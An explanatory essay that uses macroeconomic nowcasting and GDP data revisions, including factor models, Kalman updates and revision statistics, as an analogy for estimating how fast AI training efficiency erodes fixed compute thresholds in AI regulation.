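# Macroeconomic nowcasting and data revisions as a model for estimating current AI efficiency

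## Why interest rates and compute thresholds are both set on outdated estimates

Macroeconomic nowcasting means estimating the current state of an economy before official figures are available. Central banks rely on it because they set interest rates based partly on current output, but statistical agencies publish output figures late and revise them for years. Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) models by the amount of computation used to train them have a similar problem. The computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, but researchers learn of the fall late, and their estimates of its speed differ widely. The models that developers can train below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable over time, at a rate nobody knows well.

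### A rate decision in an unfinished quarter

On 18 March 2026, the US Federal Reserve kept its policy interest rate in a range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent. The first quarter had thirteen days left, and the first figure for that quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) was six weeks away. The Federal Reserve (2026) began its description of the economy with the words "available indicators suggest".

The latest GDP figure available to the rate-setting committee covered the last quarter of 2025 and was still being revised. On 20 February, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, first estimated that quarter's growth at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). The second estimate, scheduled for 13 March in BEA's *Economic Release Schedule Update*, halved that to 0.7 percent five days before the decision. Three weeks after the decision,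 *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) lowered it to 0.5 percent. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 had delayed all three releases, but the committee would have had only the second estimate on the original schedule too.

Economists distinguish the period a figure describes, called its reference period, from the date the figure was published. A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. Growth for the last quarter of 2025 is 0.7 percent in the vintage of 18 March 2026 and 0.5 percent in the vintage of 9 April. Anyone judging the March decision fairly has to use the 0.7 percent figure, because the committee did not have the later one.

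The first quarter of 2026 went through the same cycle. BEA published *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) on 30 April, one day after the end of the next meeting listed in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)*. The early figures below are from the June edition of BEA's third-estimate release, and the latest one is from the series of releases ending with BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

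| Date in 2026 | Event | Published growth for the first quarter (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The quarter begins | none |
| 18 March | The Federal Reserve holds its rate | none |
| 31 March | The quarter ends | none |
| 29 April | The Federal Reserve's next meeting ends | none |
| 30 April | BEA publishes the advance (first) estimate | 2.0% |
| 28 May | BEA publishes the second estimate | 1.6% |
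| 25 June | BEA publishes the third estimate | 2.1% |
| 30 September | BEA publishes its annual update | 2.5% |

In late May the quarter looked weaker than it had in the first estimate, but by the end of September it looked stronger than in any earlier estimate.

The figures change because the data behind them arrive in stages. For most components of GDP, the first figure is based on two or three months of source data that are themselves subject to revision, according to BEA's glossary entry for *advance quarterly estimates*. The most complete sources take much longer. Tabulations of business tax returns for 2023 entered the accounts only in the September 2026 update, and BEA warned in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) that even preliminary tax data for 2024 would not be ready. At that pace, the tax returns for 2026 will enter GDP in 2029. BEA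 (2026) explained in August that an annual update typically goes back five years, and this one went back to the first quarter of 2021. A later comprehensive update, usually every five years, also introduces new definitions and methods. After all these revisions, the figure differs from the advance estimate by an average of 1.2 percentage points, according to BEA (2023).

BEA could avoid most of these revisions by waiting for complete source data. But according to *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (BEA, 2026), that can take years, and by then the figure would have lost much of its use. BEA therefore publishes an estimate at 30 days and revises it later.

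The same situation recurs at other meetings. In September 2026, the committee raised its range to 3.75 to 4 percent, according to the market news service MNI. Second-quarter growth was then estimated at 1.5 percent, and two weeks later the annual update raised it to 2.2 percent. The stronger figure was consistent with the rate rise, but the committee could not have counted on it. When the committee meets on 8 and 9 December, the fourth quarter will have about three weeks left, and BEA is scheduled to publish the first figure for that quarter on 28 January 2027, according to its *Release Schedule*.

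GDP figures are delayed in other countries too. *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) reports that the first figure comes out about four weeks after the quarter ends in the United States and the United Kingdom, six in Japan and eight in Canada. Data on employment, industrial production, trade and business sentiment come out sooner and more often. A nowcast uses such data to estimate the current value of something whose official figure is not yet out, usually by weighting each new number by how reliable it has been. Almost every central bank now has a nowcasting model.

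Even a perfect nowcast of output would not give a central bank all it needs to set interest rates. The decision depends mainly on the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and the output the economy can sustain without rising inflation. If output is above the sustainable level, the case for a higher rate grows. No survey or tax return records the sustainable level, so economists have to infer it, and their estimate changes when the GDP data change.

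### Compute thresholds and the efficiency of training

The counterpart of the interest rate in AI regulation is an amount of computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations, a form of computer arithmetic, so the usual unit is the FLOP. FLOP is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In the paper's example, one Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A developer would need about 5,300 of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, and more in practice, because real training runs fall short of the rated speed.

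A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a government or treaty body bans or regulates a training run. A threshold above which runs are banned is a cap. Other thresholds trigger duties, such as notifying an authority and testing the model for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties of this sort on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an example treaty that uses both kinds of threshold. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, obtain approval beforehand and accept monitoring. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI chose these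 numbers.

How much harm a misplaced threshold does depends on whether it is a filter or a cap. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as a first filter. Models above the threshold get a closer assessment, which determines the safeguards they need. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models go through an unnecessary assessment, and if it is too high, a risky model escapes scrutiny. A cap has no second stage to correct a mistake. In MIRI's account, a cap that is too low forgoes a great deal of value, while one that is too high could allow the system the treaty exists to prevent.

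Regulators would rather limit dangerous capabilities directly, but they can measure those only once a model exists, and MIRI argues that it may be too late to contain the model by then. Developers can calculate training compute in advance from the plan for a run, and outsiders can check the figure against chip usage. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small developers. Critics, including Hooker (2024), doubt that compute tracks risk well enough to be a basis for regulation. Hooker also expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

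Obsolescence is where the efficiency of training comes in. AI efficiency is the capability a developer obtains per unit of training compute. It rises when researchers find better algorithms or assemble better training data, and a gain of 3× means that the same capability needs one third of the compute. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, combines the two quantities into effective compute:

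effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base date

If efficiency grows by a constant factor *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP made *t* years after the base date has an effective compute of *C* × *g*ᵗ. A threshold fixes *C*, but *g*ᵗ keeps growing. MIRI uses a gain of about 3× a year from earlier research, but notes that newer data point to a much faster trend. The Epoch AI post gives 10× as its author's best guess, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Under a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest permitted run has the following effective compute.

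| Efficiency gain per year | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 50× | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

After one year, an unchanged threshold permits three times the original effective compute at the slower of the two central rates and ten times at the faster. The same happens with lower thresholds, such as the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. At 10× a year, a run of that size could do after two years what a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap could do at the start.

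MIRI's treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, which could slow the drift once the treaty is in force, but not before. MIRI expects that such an agreement could not take effect for one to two years. In that time, efficiency would grow 3× to 9× on the slower estimate and 10× to 100× on the faster one. If negotiators based the cap on today's models, models would be considerably better by the time it took effect.

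Stale data does more harm here than in monetary policy because these factors are so large. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is about 1 percent larger after six months, so a central bank that mistook a six-month-old level of GDP for the current one would make only a small error, though even that can matter when the output gap is a percent or two. A regulator who made the same mistake with AI efficiency would understate the effective compute of a permitted run by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency grows 3× a year, or 3.2 if it grows 10×. Projecting the old estimate forward at an assumed growth rate helps, but the regulator does not know the true rate. Over six months, assuming 10× instead of 3× changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8.

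### The correspondence and its weak points

Laid side by side, the two problems have the same parts.

| Setting an interest rate | Setting a compute threshold |
|---|---|
| GDP, which agencies publish late and then revise | AI efficiency, which researchers estimate late and then revise |
| Monthly data on jobs, production and trade | Test scores, release dates and compute estimates for individual models |
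| The interest rate, which the central bank sets exactly | The threshold, which the regulator sets exactly |
| The sustainable level of output, which nobody observes | The level of effective compute that is dangerous, which nobody knows |
| The output gap | The distance between the effective compute a threshold permits and the dangerous level |

In each column, a policymaker sets one number precisely but has to judge it against two others, one known late and one never observed. MIRI says plainly that nobody knows the unobserved number for AI, which is how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI system that can do AI research by itself. A regulator with a perfect figure for AI efficiency would know how much effective compute a threshold allows, but not whether that amount was safe. Similarly, a central bank with perfect GDP data would still have to guess at the sustainable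 level of GDP.

The match in the first row is looser than it looks, because higher interest rates reduce GDP by slowing spending, whereas a compute threshold does not act on efficiency in that way. A regulator uses the threshold to control the effective compute of the largest permitted run, which is physical compute multiplied by efficiency. The threshold limits only physical compute, so a fixed threshold permits more effective compute as efficiency grows.

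The data differ too. Economists can eventually check a first estimate of GDP against tax returns and full surveys, which arrive on a published calendar. Estimates of AI efficiency depend on training compute figures that outsiders often lack, as the Epoch AI post points out, and the tests that measure capability become too easy within a few years. For some models the fuller data may never arrive, which weakens any method that compares early figures with later ones to judge how far to trust the early ones.

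The two cases may differ most in the consequences of error. If a central bank overestimates the sustainable level of output and keeps its interest rate too low, inflation will eventually rise. That does harm, but the bank can see it in the data and raise the rate. A regulator who overestimates the safe level of effective compute may get no such warning before a developer trains a dangerous model. If MIRI is right that such a model could be impossible to contain, lowering the threshold afterwards would not undo the mistake.

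## How a nowcast combines partial and late data

When the Federal Reserve met on 18 March 2026, there was no GDP figure yet for the first quarter. But figures on manufacturing, employment, retail sales, foreign trade, housing starts and household income had come out in the first half of that month, according to the calendar on the *GDPNow* page of the Atlanta Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks. Such figures cover different months, come in different units and often give conflicting signals about the economy.

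Central banks once relied on judgement and small models called bridge equations to combine partial and late data. A bridge equation regresses quarterly GDP growth on one or a few indicators, such as industrial production over the quarter. If the March figure is missing, a second model has to forecast it first. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues point out that this approach needs a different model for each pattern of missing data and gives no systematic way to explain why a new figure changed the estimate.

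In *Nowcasting*, Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008) proposed a single dynamic factor model for all the data. They applied it to about 200 monthly US series, published in 35 releases a month, and updated the GDP estimate after every release. Most central-bank nowcasts now use some version of this method.

### Many series, few factors

Economic series tend to rise and fall together because they respond to the same underlying conditions. In a recession, for example, employment, production, orders and retail sales all weaken. A dynamic factor model represents those conditions with a few unobserved variables, called common factors, so economists don't have to estimate a separate coefficient for each series. With 200 series and only a few decades of quarterly GDP data, those estimates would mostly reflect noise.

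The model consists of three equations:

yₜ = Λfₜ + eₜ  (observation equation)

fₜ = Afₜ₋₁ + uₜ  (state equation)

eₜ = Deₜ₋₁ + vₜ  (series-specific part)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yₜ | The *n* data series in month *t*, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 |
| fₜ | The *r* common factors in month *t*, where *r* is much smaller than *n* |
| Λ | The loadings, an *n* × *r* matrix showing how strongly each series responds to each factor |
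| eₜ | The part of each series that the factors do not explain |
| A | An *r* × *r* matrix showing how much of last month's factors carries over into this month |
| uₜ | New shocks to the factors, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance Q |
| D | A diagonal matrix showing how much of each series-specific part carries over |
| vₜ | New shocks to the individual series, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance R |

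With a single factor, the observation equation sets employment growth in a given month equal to the factor times employment's loading, plus a term specific to employment. If A is 0.9, 90 percent of the factor's distance from its average carries over into the next month. Together the equations form a state-space model, in which an unobserved quantity changes over time and economists see it only through noisy indicators. According to Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, one factor has been enough for most successful applications to GDP.

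The simple version of the model assumes that the series-specific parts are unrelated to each other. If employment and industrial production are both higher than expected, the model therefore treats them as two independent pieces of evidence that the factor has risen. Small violations of this assumption do little harm, but near-duplicate series do more because the same evidence is counted twice. This is one reason why adding data can make a nowcast worse. The New York Fed's current model has only 35 series, mostly the headline figures of major reports. Its staff dropped capacity utilisation because it moves so closely with industrial production.

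Before the model can produce a nowcast, economists have to estimate the loadings Λ and the carry-over matrix A from past data. Giannone and colleagues used a two-step method. First, they cut the dataset off at the last month for which every series had a figure. They used principal components to find the weighted averages of the series that captured most of their common movement, then regressions on those averages to estimate Λ and A. Second, they kept Λ and A fixed and estimated the factors again from the full dataset, including the most recent and incomplete months.

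### From monthly factors to quarterly GDP

GDP has a figure only once a quarter, while the factors are monthly. To connect them, the model includes an unobserved monthly growth rate of GDP, which responds to the factors like any other series. Quarterly growth is then a weighted sum of monthly growth rates. To find the weights for the first quarter, compare each month with the same month of the previous quarter, writing *g* for growth during a month:

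January against October: g(Nov) + g(Dec) + g(Jan)

February against November: g(Dec) + g(Jan) + g(Feb)

March against December: g(Jan) + g(Feb) + g(Mar)

Quarterly growth is approximately the average of the three lines:

quarterly growth ≈ ⅓ g(Nov) + ⅔ g(Dec) + g(Jan) + ⅔ g(Feb) + ⅓ g(Mar)

If GDP grows by 0.2 percent every month, the formula correctly gives 0.6 percent for the quarter. The published US figure is an annual rate, roughly four times as large. January's growth counts three times as much as March's because it raises the level of output in all three months of the quarter, while March's raises it only in the last. November, December and January carry two thirds of the total weight, so a nowcaster with good data up to January already knows a good deal about the first quarter.

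### The Kalman update

The Kalman filter is the algorithm that updates the estimate of the factors when new data arrive. It is easiest to follow with one unobserved quantity *x*, say the current growth rate, and one indicator that measures it directly but with noise. Before the release, the estimate is *m*, and the variance of its error is *P* (the prior variance). The new figure is *z* = *x* + noise, and the noise has variance *R*. The difference *z* − *m* is the surprise. The filter moves the estimate by a fraction *K* of the surprise, called the gain:

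new estimate = m + K(z − m)

If *K* is 0, the new figure has no effect, and if *K* is 1, it replaces the old estimate. The best value is the one that makes the remaining error as small as possible. The error of the new estimate is (1 − *K*) times the old error minus *K* times the noise. Since the two are independent, its variance is

(1 − K)²P + K²R

Setting the derivative with respect to *K* to zero gives −2(1 − *K*)*P* + 2*KR* = 0, and therefore

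K = P / (P + R)

The gain *K* is the prior variance *P* divided by the sum of *P* and the noise variance. The variance of the new estimate is then (1 − *K*)*P*, which is always smaller than *P*.

In an invented example, the estimate of growth is 2 percent with a variance of 1, and an indicator with a noise variance of 3 comes in at 3 percent. The gain is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the estimate rises to 2.25 percent and its variance falls to 0.75. If the indicator had a noise variance of only 0.25, the same reading would have a gain of 0.8 and raise the estimate to 2.8 percent. The formula works equally well for quantities other than GDP that are measured with noise, such as AI efficiency.

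Between months, the filter uses the state equation to project the estimate forward. In the one-variable case, with carry-over *a* and shock variance *Q*, the variance *P* becomes *a*²*P* + *Q*. If *a* is 0.9 and *Q* is 0.4, the variance of 0.75 from the example grows back to about 1.0 after one month without data, which cancels the improvement from the noisy indicator.

### Missing figures at the ragged edge

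Real datasets never end neatly. Surveys published in March describe March, while the industrial production figure published in March describes February. Other series lag further behind. In 2025, January's consumer spending entered a weekly nowcast only in the update of 28 February, and January's imports only in that of 7 March, according to a paper by two New York Fed economists, O’Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*. In the third week of March, the data for the first quarter therefore typically look like this:

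| Series | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business surveys | published | published | published |
| Industrial production | published | published | missing |
| Consumer spending | published | missing | missing |
| Imports | published | missing | missing |

Economists call this uneven end of the dataset the ragged edge, or "jagged edge" in Giannone and colleagues' term. The Kalman filter can use every published cell. Cutting the table off after January would discard the surveys, which contain the only direct information about March. For a missing figure, Giannone and colleagues set the noise variance *R* to infinity, so the gain *P*/(*P* + *R*) is zero and the missing figure has no influence. The estimate for March then depends on the March surveys and on what the state equation carries forward from February.

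Because the series overlap, losing a few of them is often tolerable. The New York Fed's *Central Banking Seminar Presentation* (2019) describes a test prompted by that winter's government shutdown, which had delayed several official releases. The distribution of nowcast errors was almost the same with or without the delayed releases.

### How each release moves the nowcast

In the full model, with many series and several months, the update keeps the same form. The change in the nowcast is the sum, over all new releases, of each release's weight times its surprise:

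change in nowcast = Σ weight × (published figure − figure the model predicted)

For a single release, the weight is the covariance between GDP growth and the surprise, divided by the variance of the surprise. In the one-variable case, this equals *P*/(*P* + *R*). When several figures come out at once, the model calculates their weights jointly to avoid counting overlapping information twice.

In an invented example, the model predicts that retail sales grew by 0.3 percent in February, and the published figure is 0.8 percent, a surprise of 0.5 points. If retail sales have a weight of 0.6, the nowcast rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, from 1.5 to 1.8 percent. Had sales grown by only 0.1 percent, the surprise would have been −0.2 points, and the nowcast would have fallen by 0.12 points even though sales rose. Even a strong figure doesn't change the nowcast if it matches the prediction.

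The New York Fed publishes this breakdown every Friday. On 7 July 2023, for example, its nowcast was 0.6 points lower than a week earlier, and the bank traced the fall to weak manufacturing surveys and trade figures. Revisions to published figures and new estimates of the model's parameters can also move the nowcast. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, who built the current version, report in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (2023) that these together accounted for about 16 percent of its movement between 2017 and 2019.

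The weight of a series also depends on the date. Surveys move the nowcast most at the start of a quarter, when little else is available, so a less reliable indicator can be valuable because it arrives early. The survey weights shrink as figures on production, spending and trade arrive. O'Keeffe and Petrova found that they had fallen to zero by the end of the quarter.

### Factors or components

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow instead estimates the same figure by forecasting the components of GDP and adding them up. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports, plus the change in inventories. GDPNow divides these further into 13 components and forecasts each one with methods close to those BEA uses. It also contains a dynamic factor model, but uses it only to fill in monthly figures that are not yet published. The staff make no manual adjustments and do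 not change the code mid-quarter.

GDPNow forecasts the components of GDP with a mixture of separate methods, so it does not produce a probability range around the total. The New York Fed's factor model does, but unlike GDPNow, it does not add up the components of GDP, and nothing in it requires imports to be subtracted. Because imports usually rise when demand is strong, higher imports than expected have on average raised the model's nowcast. The model also gives consumption, about 70 percent of GDP, a surprisingly small weight.

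O’Keeffe and Petrova combined the two designs. Their model uses a common set of factors, estimated from 43 series, to forecast six components of GDP. It then adds up the components' growth rates:

GDP growth = Σ (component's share of GDP in the previous quarter × component's growth)

Imports enter with a negative share. Because one model produces all the forecasts, it can still give a probability range for the total and trace each change in the total to the data release that caused it.

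The two designs diverged widely in the first quarter of 2025, when imports jumped as American companies stocked up on foreign goods before new tariffs took effect. On 18 April, the New York Fed's factor model put GDP growth at 2.58 percent and the component-based model put it at −3.16 percent. The January import figures alone had lowered the component-based nowcast by 2 points. O'Keeffe and Petrova warned that goods companies had imported but not yet sold would show up as higher inventories and offset part of the fall. They calculated that the nowcast would have been −0.79 percent without the import surprises. BEA's first estimate, published on 30 April, was −0.3 percent, so both models had missed by about 2.9 points, in opposite directions. The factor model had given too little weight to the imports, and the component-based model had counted them in full before any figures on the matching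 inventories were available.

Over a longer period the combined model does better. Across 75 quarters from 2006 to 2024, leaving out three extreme ones, its root-mean-square error was about 15 percent lower on average than that of the factor model. (This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count heavily.) Its probability forecasts scored about 20 percent better. The true advantage may be smaller, because O'Keeffe and Petrova compared dozens of versions of the model on the same quarters. Over 51 quarters, the combined model was more accurate than GDPNow until about six weeks before the GDP release, and less accurate after that. This makes sense, since GDPNow imitates BEA's methods, which helps most when most of BEA's source data are out.

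### How large the errors are

Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the New York Fed's current model would have shown on each date since 2006, using only data available at the time. Its root-mean-square errors against BEA's first estimate, in percentage points, were as follows (converted here from the reported mean squared errors).

| Time before BEA's first estimate | 2006 to 2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
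|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Four weeks | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, the nowcast's error fell by about a quarter over the last eight weeks. After the pandemic, the error was roughly twice as large and did not fall over those weeks. The largest error in the later period was for the first quarter of 2022, when the final nowcast was 4.1 percent and BEA's first estimate was −1.4 percent.

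A more recent evaluation of GDPNow covers forecasts published or reconstructed for the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025. Just before the release, the average absolute error was 0.77 points and the root-mean-square error was 1.17. The Atlanta Fed concludes that there is no compelling evidence that GDPNow is more accurate than professional forecasters. Its earlier *GDPNow and Then* (2016) also found little difference about two weeks before the release, when GDPNow missed by 0.56 points on average and the consensus of forecasters surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* missed by 0.60. The main attractions of such a model are therefore that it is fast and that anyone can trace how it produces its estimates, more than that it is more accurate.

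A nowcast should at least beat a naive model that uses only past GDP. The New York Fed's seminar material compares professional forecasts with those of such a model for 1985 to 2014. The professionals were much more accurate for the current quarter, but growth beyond the next quarter was hardly predictable. So monthly data is mostly useful for estimating current growth.

Even that advantage nearly disappeared after the pandemic. In a rough check using the quarterly figures in Almuzara and colleagues' paper, guessing 2 percent every quarter from the last quarter of 2020 through the first quarter of 2023 would have given a root-mean-square error of 3.0 points, against 2.8 for the nowcast one day before the release. Assuming that each quarter would repeat the one before was clearly worse, with an error of 3.8 from the start of 2021, against 2.9 for the nowcast over the same period. Ten quarters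 are a small sample, and growth in those years was unusually erratic, but a nowcast that barely beat a constant guess would have added little to what a committee already knew.

All these errors are measured against BEA's first estimate, which BEA later revises. For the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, a reconstruction of the New York Fed's original model gives a final nowcast of −3.6 percent. That nowcast was only 0.2 percentage points from BEA's first estimate of −3.8 percent, but more than 4 points from later estimates, which put the fall at more than 8 percent.

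### What the pandemic broke

The New York Fed published its nowcast weekly from April 2016 until September 2021, when it stopped because the extreme figures of the pandemic had made the model too difficult to estimate. It resumed publication in September 2023 with the rebuilt version.

The trouble arose because the equations above assumed that the variances Q and R were constant, so the weights reflected the size of shocks in ordinary times. In such a model, a surprise 40 times the usual size moves the nowcast 40 times as far. In April 2020, US payrolls fell by 20.2 million, far more than in any earlier month in the data. Re-estimating the model with such figures also distorts its parameters, and the distortion can last after the economy has returned to normal.

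Almuzara and colleagues made the variances flexible in two ways. The volatility σₜ of each shock can now drift from month to month:

ln σₜ² = ln σₜ₋₁² + γυₜ

Here υₜ is a random shock with variance 1, and γ sets how fast volatility can change. The model also multiplies each shock by an outlier term *s*, which is 1 in most months but can be between 2 and 5 when a figure is extreme. Drifting volatility is suited to a long turbulent period and the outlier term to a single extreme month.

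In the earlier example, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3 gave a gain of 0.25, so a surprise of 10 points would move the estimate by 2.5 points. If an outlier term of 4 multiplies the indicator's noise, the noise variance rises sixteenfold to 48, the gain drops to 0.02, and the same surprise moves the estimate by only 0.2 points. But if the economy has become more volatile, so that the prior variance rises to 16 while the noise variance stays at 3, the gain is 0.84 and the estimate moves by 8.4 points. The model separates the two cases by comparing series. Large errors in one series raise that series' own noise variance, while large errors across related series raise the variance of the factor they share.

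Other new parts of the rebuilt model include a slowly changing long-run growth rate and a separate factor for the pandemic months. The estimation method also now produces probability ranges directly. Before the pandemic, these changes would have improved accuracy only slightly. The root-mean-square error one day before the release was 1.1 points, against 1.2 for the old model, and there was no consistent gain four or eight weeks before the release. Almuzara and colleagues give no errors for the old model in the quarters after the pandemic, so their figures do not show how much the rebuilding improved accuracy in the conditions it was meant for.

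Had the new model been running in 2020, its nowcast of second-quarter GDP growth would have fallen to −143.1 percent when the April employment figures came out in early May. That is impossible, because output cannot shrink by more than 100 percent, even at an annual rate. By late July the nowcast would have recovered to −36.6 percent, close to BEA's first estimate of −32.9 percent. The third-quarter nowcast would have started at −54.1 percent, reached 51 percent in early July and ended at 24.9 percent, compared with BEA's first estimate of 33.1 percent.

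This reconstruction makes the model look better than it would have in real time, because its designers knew how the pandemic had gone. They switched the pandemic factor on in March 2020 and off after September, and nobody could have planned that timing in the spring. Other evidence suggests that ordinary factor models got the direction right in time. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues ran such models on the data available in 2020 for seven advanced economies, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. By mid-April, based on surveys alone, the nowcasts showed declines close to 10 percent or worse at an annual rate. The size of the fall was much harder to estimate, and the nowcasts kept dropping into May.

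The New York Fed model's probability ranges did worse than its central estimates. At the end of the second quarter's nowcast, the range meant to contain the outcome with 68 percent probability was 2.8 points wide, and the nowcast missed BEA's first estimate by 3.7 points. For the third quarter, the range was 2.7 points wide and the miss was 8.2 points. Even though it was rebuilt with the pandemic in mind, the model would have been most overconfident in these two quarters, when policymakers most needed to know how uncertain the estimates were.

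## How first figures are revised, and which revisions can be predicted

Before the pandemic, the New York Fed's final nowcasts of GDP growth had a root-mean-square error of 1.1 percentage points against BEA's first estimate. By the same measure, the first estimate differed from the latest available figure by about 1.6 points between 1999 and 2022, according to *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024). The pandemic quarters raise the second number somewhat. Even so, the official figure a committee has may be far from the economy's actual growth rate.

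If revisions to a first figure are predictable, policymakers can adjust the figure before using it. Otherwise, the first figure is already the best estimate, and they can only add a statement of how uncertain it is.

### Why the figures change

Many early revisions happen because some source data arrive late, and BEA uses preliminary results or extends past trends until they do. The news site Quartz reported that new Census Bureau data showing less health care spending helped halve the growth estimate for the last quarter of 2025. The estimate for the following quarter rose in June 2026, mainly because imports were lower than BEA had estimated.

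Seasonal adjustment causes revisions even when the raw data stay the same. Employment falls every January, for example, so statisticians subtract the normal January fall to show the underlying change. In a hypothetical case, employment normally falls by 3 million in January and this year falls by 2.9 million, so the adjusted figure is a gain of 100,000 jobs. If data from the next two Januaries lower the estimate of the normal fall to 2.95 million, the adjusted gain shrinks to 50,000, although the raw figure hasn't changed. Ghysels, Swanson and Callan (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules with Model and Data Uncertainty*, explain that the usual methods estimate the normal pattern for a month using data from before and after it. The later data don't exist yet for the latest month, so its adjusted figure may be revised as they arrive.

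A benchmark revision corrects a whole series against a fuller source. (The term is unrelated to the benchmarks that test AI models.) The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates US employment each month from a survey of employers. Once a year it replaces the March figure with a count based on the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance. It then adjusts the 11 months before March and the 9 months after it in proportion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

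Agencies also change what they measure. If the United States decided to count unpaid housework as output, every past GDP figure would change, but the old figures would not have been wrong. BEA introduces new data, methods and definitions in the same annual update, so the size of a revision doesn't show how much of it corrected an error. Because definitions and seasonal patterns keep changing, Ghysels and colleagues doubt that many series will ever have truly final data.

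### How large the revisions are

Fixler and colleagues found that the advance estimate of annualized real GDP growth differed on average by 0.45 percentage points from the second estimate, 0.58 from the third and 1.21 from the latest figure. The second and third estimates differed from the latest figure by 1.18 and 1.19 points, so waiting two more months for the third estimate barely improved accuracy by that measure.

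Most of the change comes in later revisions. The figures for nominal GDP growth show the size of each one.

| Step | Average revision, 1999 to 2022 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Advance to second estimate | 0.47 |
| Second to third estimate | 0.34 |
| Third estimate to first annual update | 0.75 |
| First to second annual update | 0.73 |
| Second to third annual update | 0.55 |
| Third annual update to latest figure | 0.64 |

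The steps add up to almost 3.5 points, but the advance estimate differs from the latest figure by only 1.29, because many revisions reverse earlier ones.

Revisions to the components of GDP are larger than revisions to the total, because some of the errors cancel out when BEA adds the components. The average revision from the advance to the latest estimate was 1.0 points for consumer services, 3.1 for imports, 4.1 for durable goods and 8.3 for business structures such as offices and factories.

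Early revisions have become smaller. BEA reports that the average change between the advance and third estimates has more than halved since 2010–2014. Fixler and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the Census Bureau, which in 2015 and 2016 began delivering monthly trade and inventory figures sooner. The average revision to exports between the first two estimates fell from 1.69 points in 2010–2014 to 0.42 in 2015–2019. Faster monthly data can do little to reduce the larger revisions that depend on annual surveys and tax returns.

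The early figures are good enough for many purposes. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) found that they correctly showed whether GDP was growing or shrinking 95 percent of the time. But they correctly showed whether growth was above, near or below its trend only 78 percent of the time, and this is often more important to a central bank.

### Mankiw and Shapiro's test

A first figure can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a statistical agency has data for two months of a quarter and has to estimate the third. If it makes the best possible forecast of the missing month, the later revision reflects only information that nobody could have had at the time, and economists call it a news revision. If the agency instead publishes the result from a small, error-prone sample, the later revision removes measurement error and is called a noise revision.

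In *News or Noise*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) showed how to tell the two kinds of revision apart. If *x* is the first figure and *y* is the later one, the revision is *y* − *x*.

| | News | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the figures | y = x + v, with v independent of x | x = y + e, with e independent of y |
| Revision | v | −e |
| Correlation of the revision with the first figure | zero | negative |
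| Correlation of the revision with the later figure | positive | zero |
| Figure that varies more over time | later | first |

Under noise, revisions are negatively correlated with first figures because an unusually high first figure is often high partly by mistake, and it falls when revision removes the mistake. Under news, a high first figure is as likely to rise as to fall.

Mankiw and Shapiro applied the test to US gross national product (GNP), then the headline measure and closely related to GDP, for 1976 to 1982. Using series with constant definitions, they compared estimates made shortly before and after the end of each quarter with those available in February 1985. Revisions were large. If the estimate published 15 days after the quarter showed no real growth, there was an 80 percent chance that the final figure would lie between −2.8 and 2.8 percent.

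But the revisions looked like news. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones. The revision from the 75-day estimate to the final figure had a correlation of 0.44 with the final figure and almost no correlation with the 75-day estimate. A regression of the total revision on the 15-day estimate had a slope of −0.01. Interest rates and stock returns didn't help predict the revisions either. The one clear exception was a small revision between the 45-day and 75-day estimates, which was positive on average.

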